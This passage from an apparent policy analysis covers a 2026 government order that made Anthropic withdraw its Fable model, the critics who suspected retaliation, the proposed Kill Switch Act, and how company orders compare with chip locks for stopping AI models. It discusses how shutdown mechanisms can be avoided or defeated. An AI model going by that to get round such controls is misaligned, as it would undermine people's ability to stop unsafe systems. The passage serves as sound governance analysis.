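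The free-market R Street Institute reached much the same conclusion as the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that strongly opposes the administration. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* calls the letter the compulsory approval system that the executive order had disclaimed, with even less process. The Brennan Center, a law and civil-liberties institute, noted that the executive order gave Commerce only a consultative role in developing the tests for new models.

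Critics also suspected a political motive. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop contract terms against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company sued. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated when Commerce sent its letter. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with similar abilities.

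This does not prove retaliation. Amazon's report was a real trigger, Commerce lifted the controls after Anthropic improved its safeguards, and OpenAI faced pressure too. But the government had published no standard for how serious a flaw must be before it withdraws a model, so nobody outside the government could check whether it had treated Anthropic like any other company. In May, 17 days before the letter, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) warned in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that handling an AI emergency without an orderly process would be "a recipe for overreach".

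Many of these critics accept that a government may sometimes need to stop a model. The Center for American Progress says the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, subject to public disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Anthropic also supports letting the government block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process.

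The Kill Switch Act would be an improvement in some respects. It requires an incident, a proportionate response, notice to users and a report to Congress, and it names a court. The commentary *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* (Charles, 2026) says in its headline that the bill would let the government shut down AI "on a whim". That is overstated, though the complaint has some merit because the bill defines lost control loosely. The bill also leaves Commerce's export powers unchanged, so an administration could avoid the new procedure by sending another letter.

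### A letter or a lock

Anthropic withdrew its models within hours, even though it thought the order was wrong. A chip lock would hardly have been faster, and one based on monthly licences might have taken weeks. The government needed no special hardware, but it depended on Anthropic's cooperation.

The letter was also more precise than a chip lock would have been, even though it cut off far more people than it named. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so customers could use those instead, whereas refusing to renew a chip licence would have stopped every model running on those chips. An order to a company can be even narrower, such as one requiring a new filter, which is how this dispute ended.

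The public also found out about the order because it had to go through people. Anthropic announced it the same day, and Bloomberg published the letter four days later. If a chip's request for an operating licence had gone unanswered instead, there would have been no letter to publish. The company's staff could also have refused to obey, but refusal could cost up to $20 million a day under Lieu's bill, which weakens this protection. The ability to refuse is also a weakness if the company itself is the danger.

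Neither method gives a court much time. Legion sued 11 days after the letter, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later, before any ruling. Judges can act faster in an emergency, but a company may prefer to negotiate with officials whose approval it will need for its next model. A better law would make an order expire after a few days unless a judge extended it, so that the government, not the company, would have to go to court.

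Governments can use company orders, like separate licences for each chip, to single out a political opponent. Buterin's shared signature would make that much harder. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) argued that the episode gave foreign customers a reason not to rely on American AI in the long term. Foreign buyers of chips with American locks would have a similar worry, but a customer who loses access to Fable can switch to another model the same day, while one whose chips have stopped must replace them.

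If an American company refused an order, the bill would let the Attorney General take it to court, and the authorities could ultimately cut off the electricity to its data centres. A lock in the chip would add little in that case, but it would help much more against an owner in another country or one whose data centre nobody had found.
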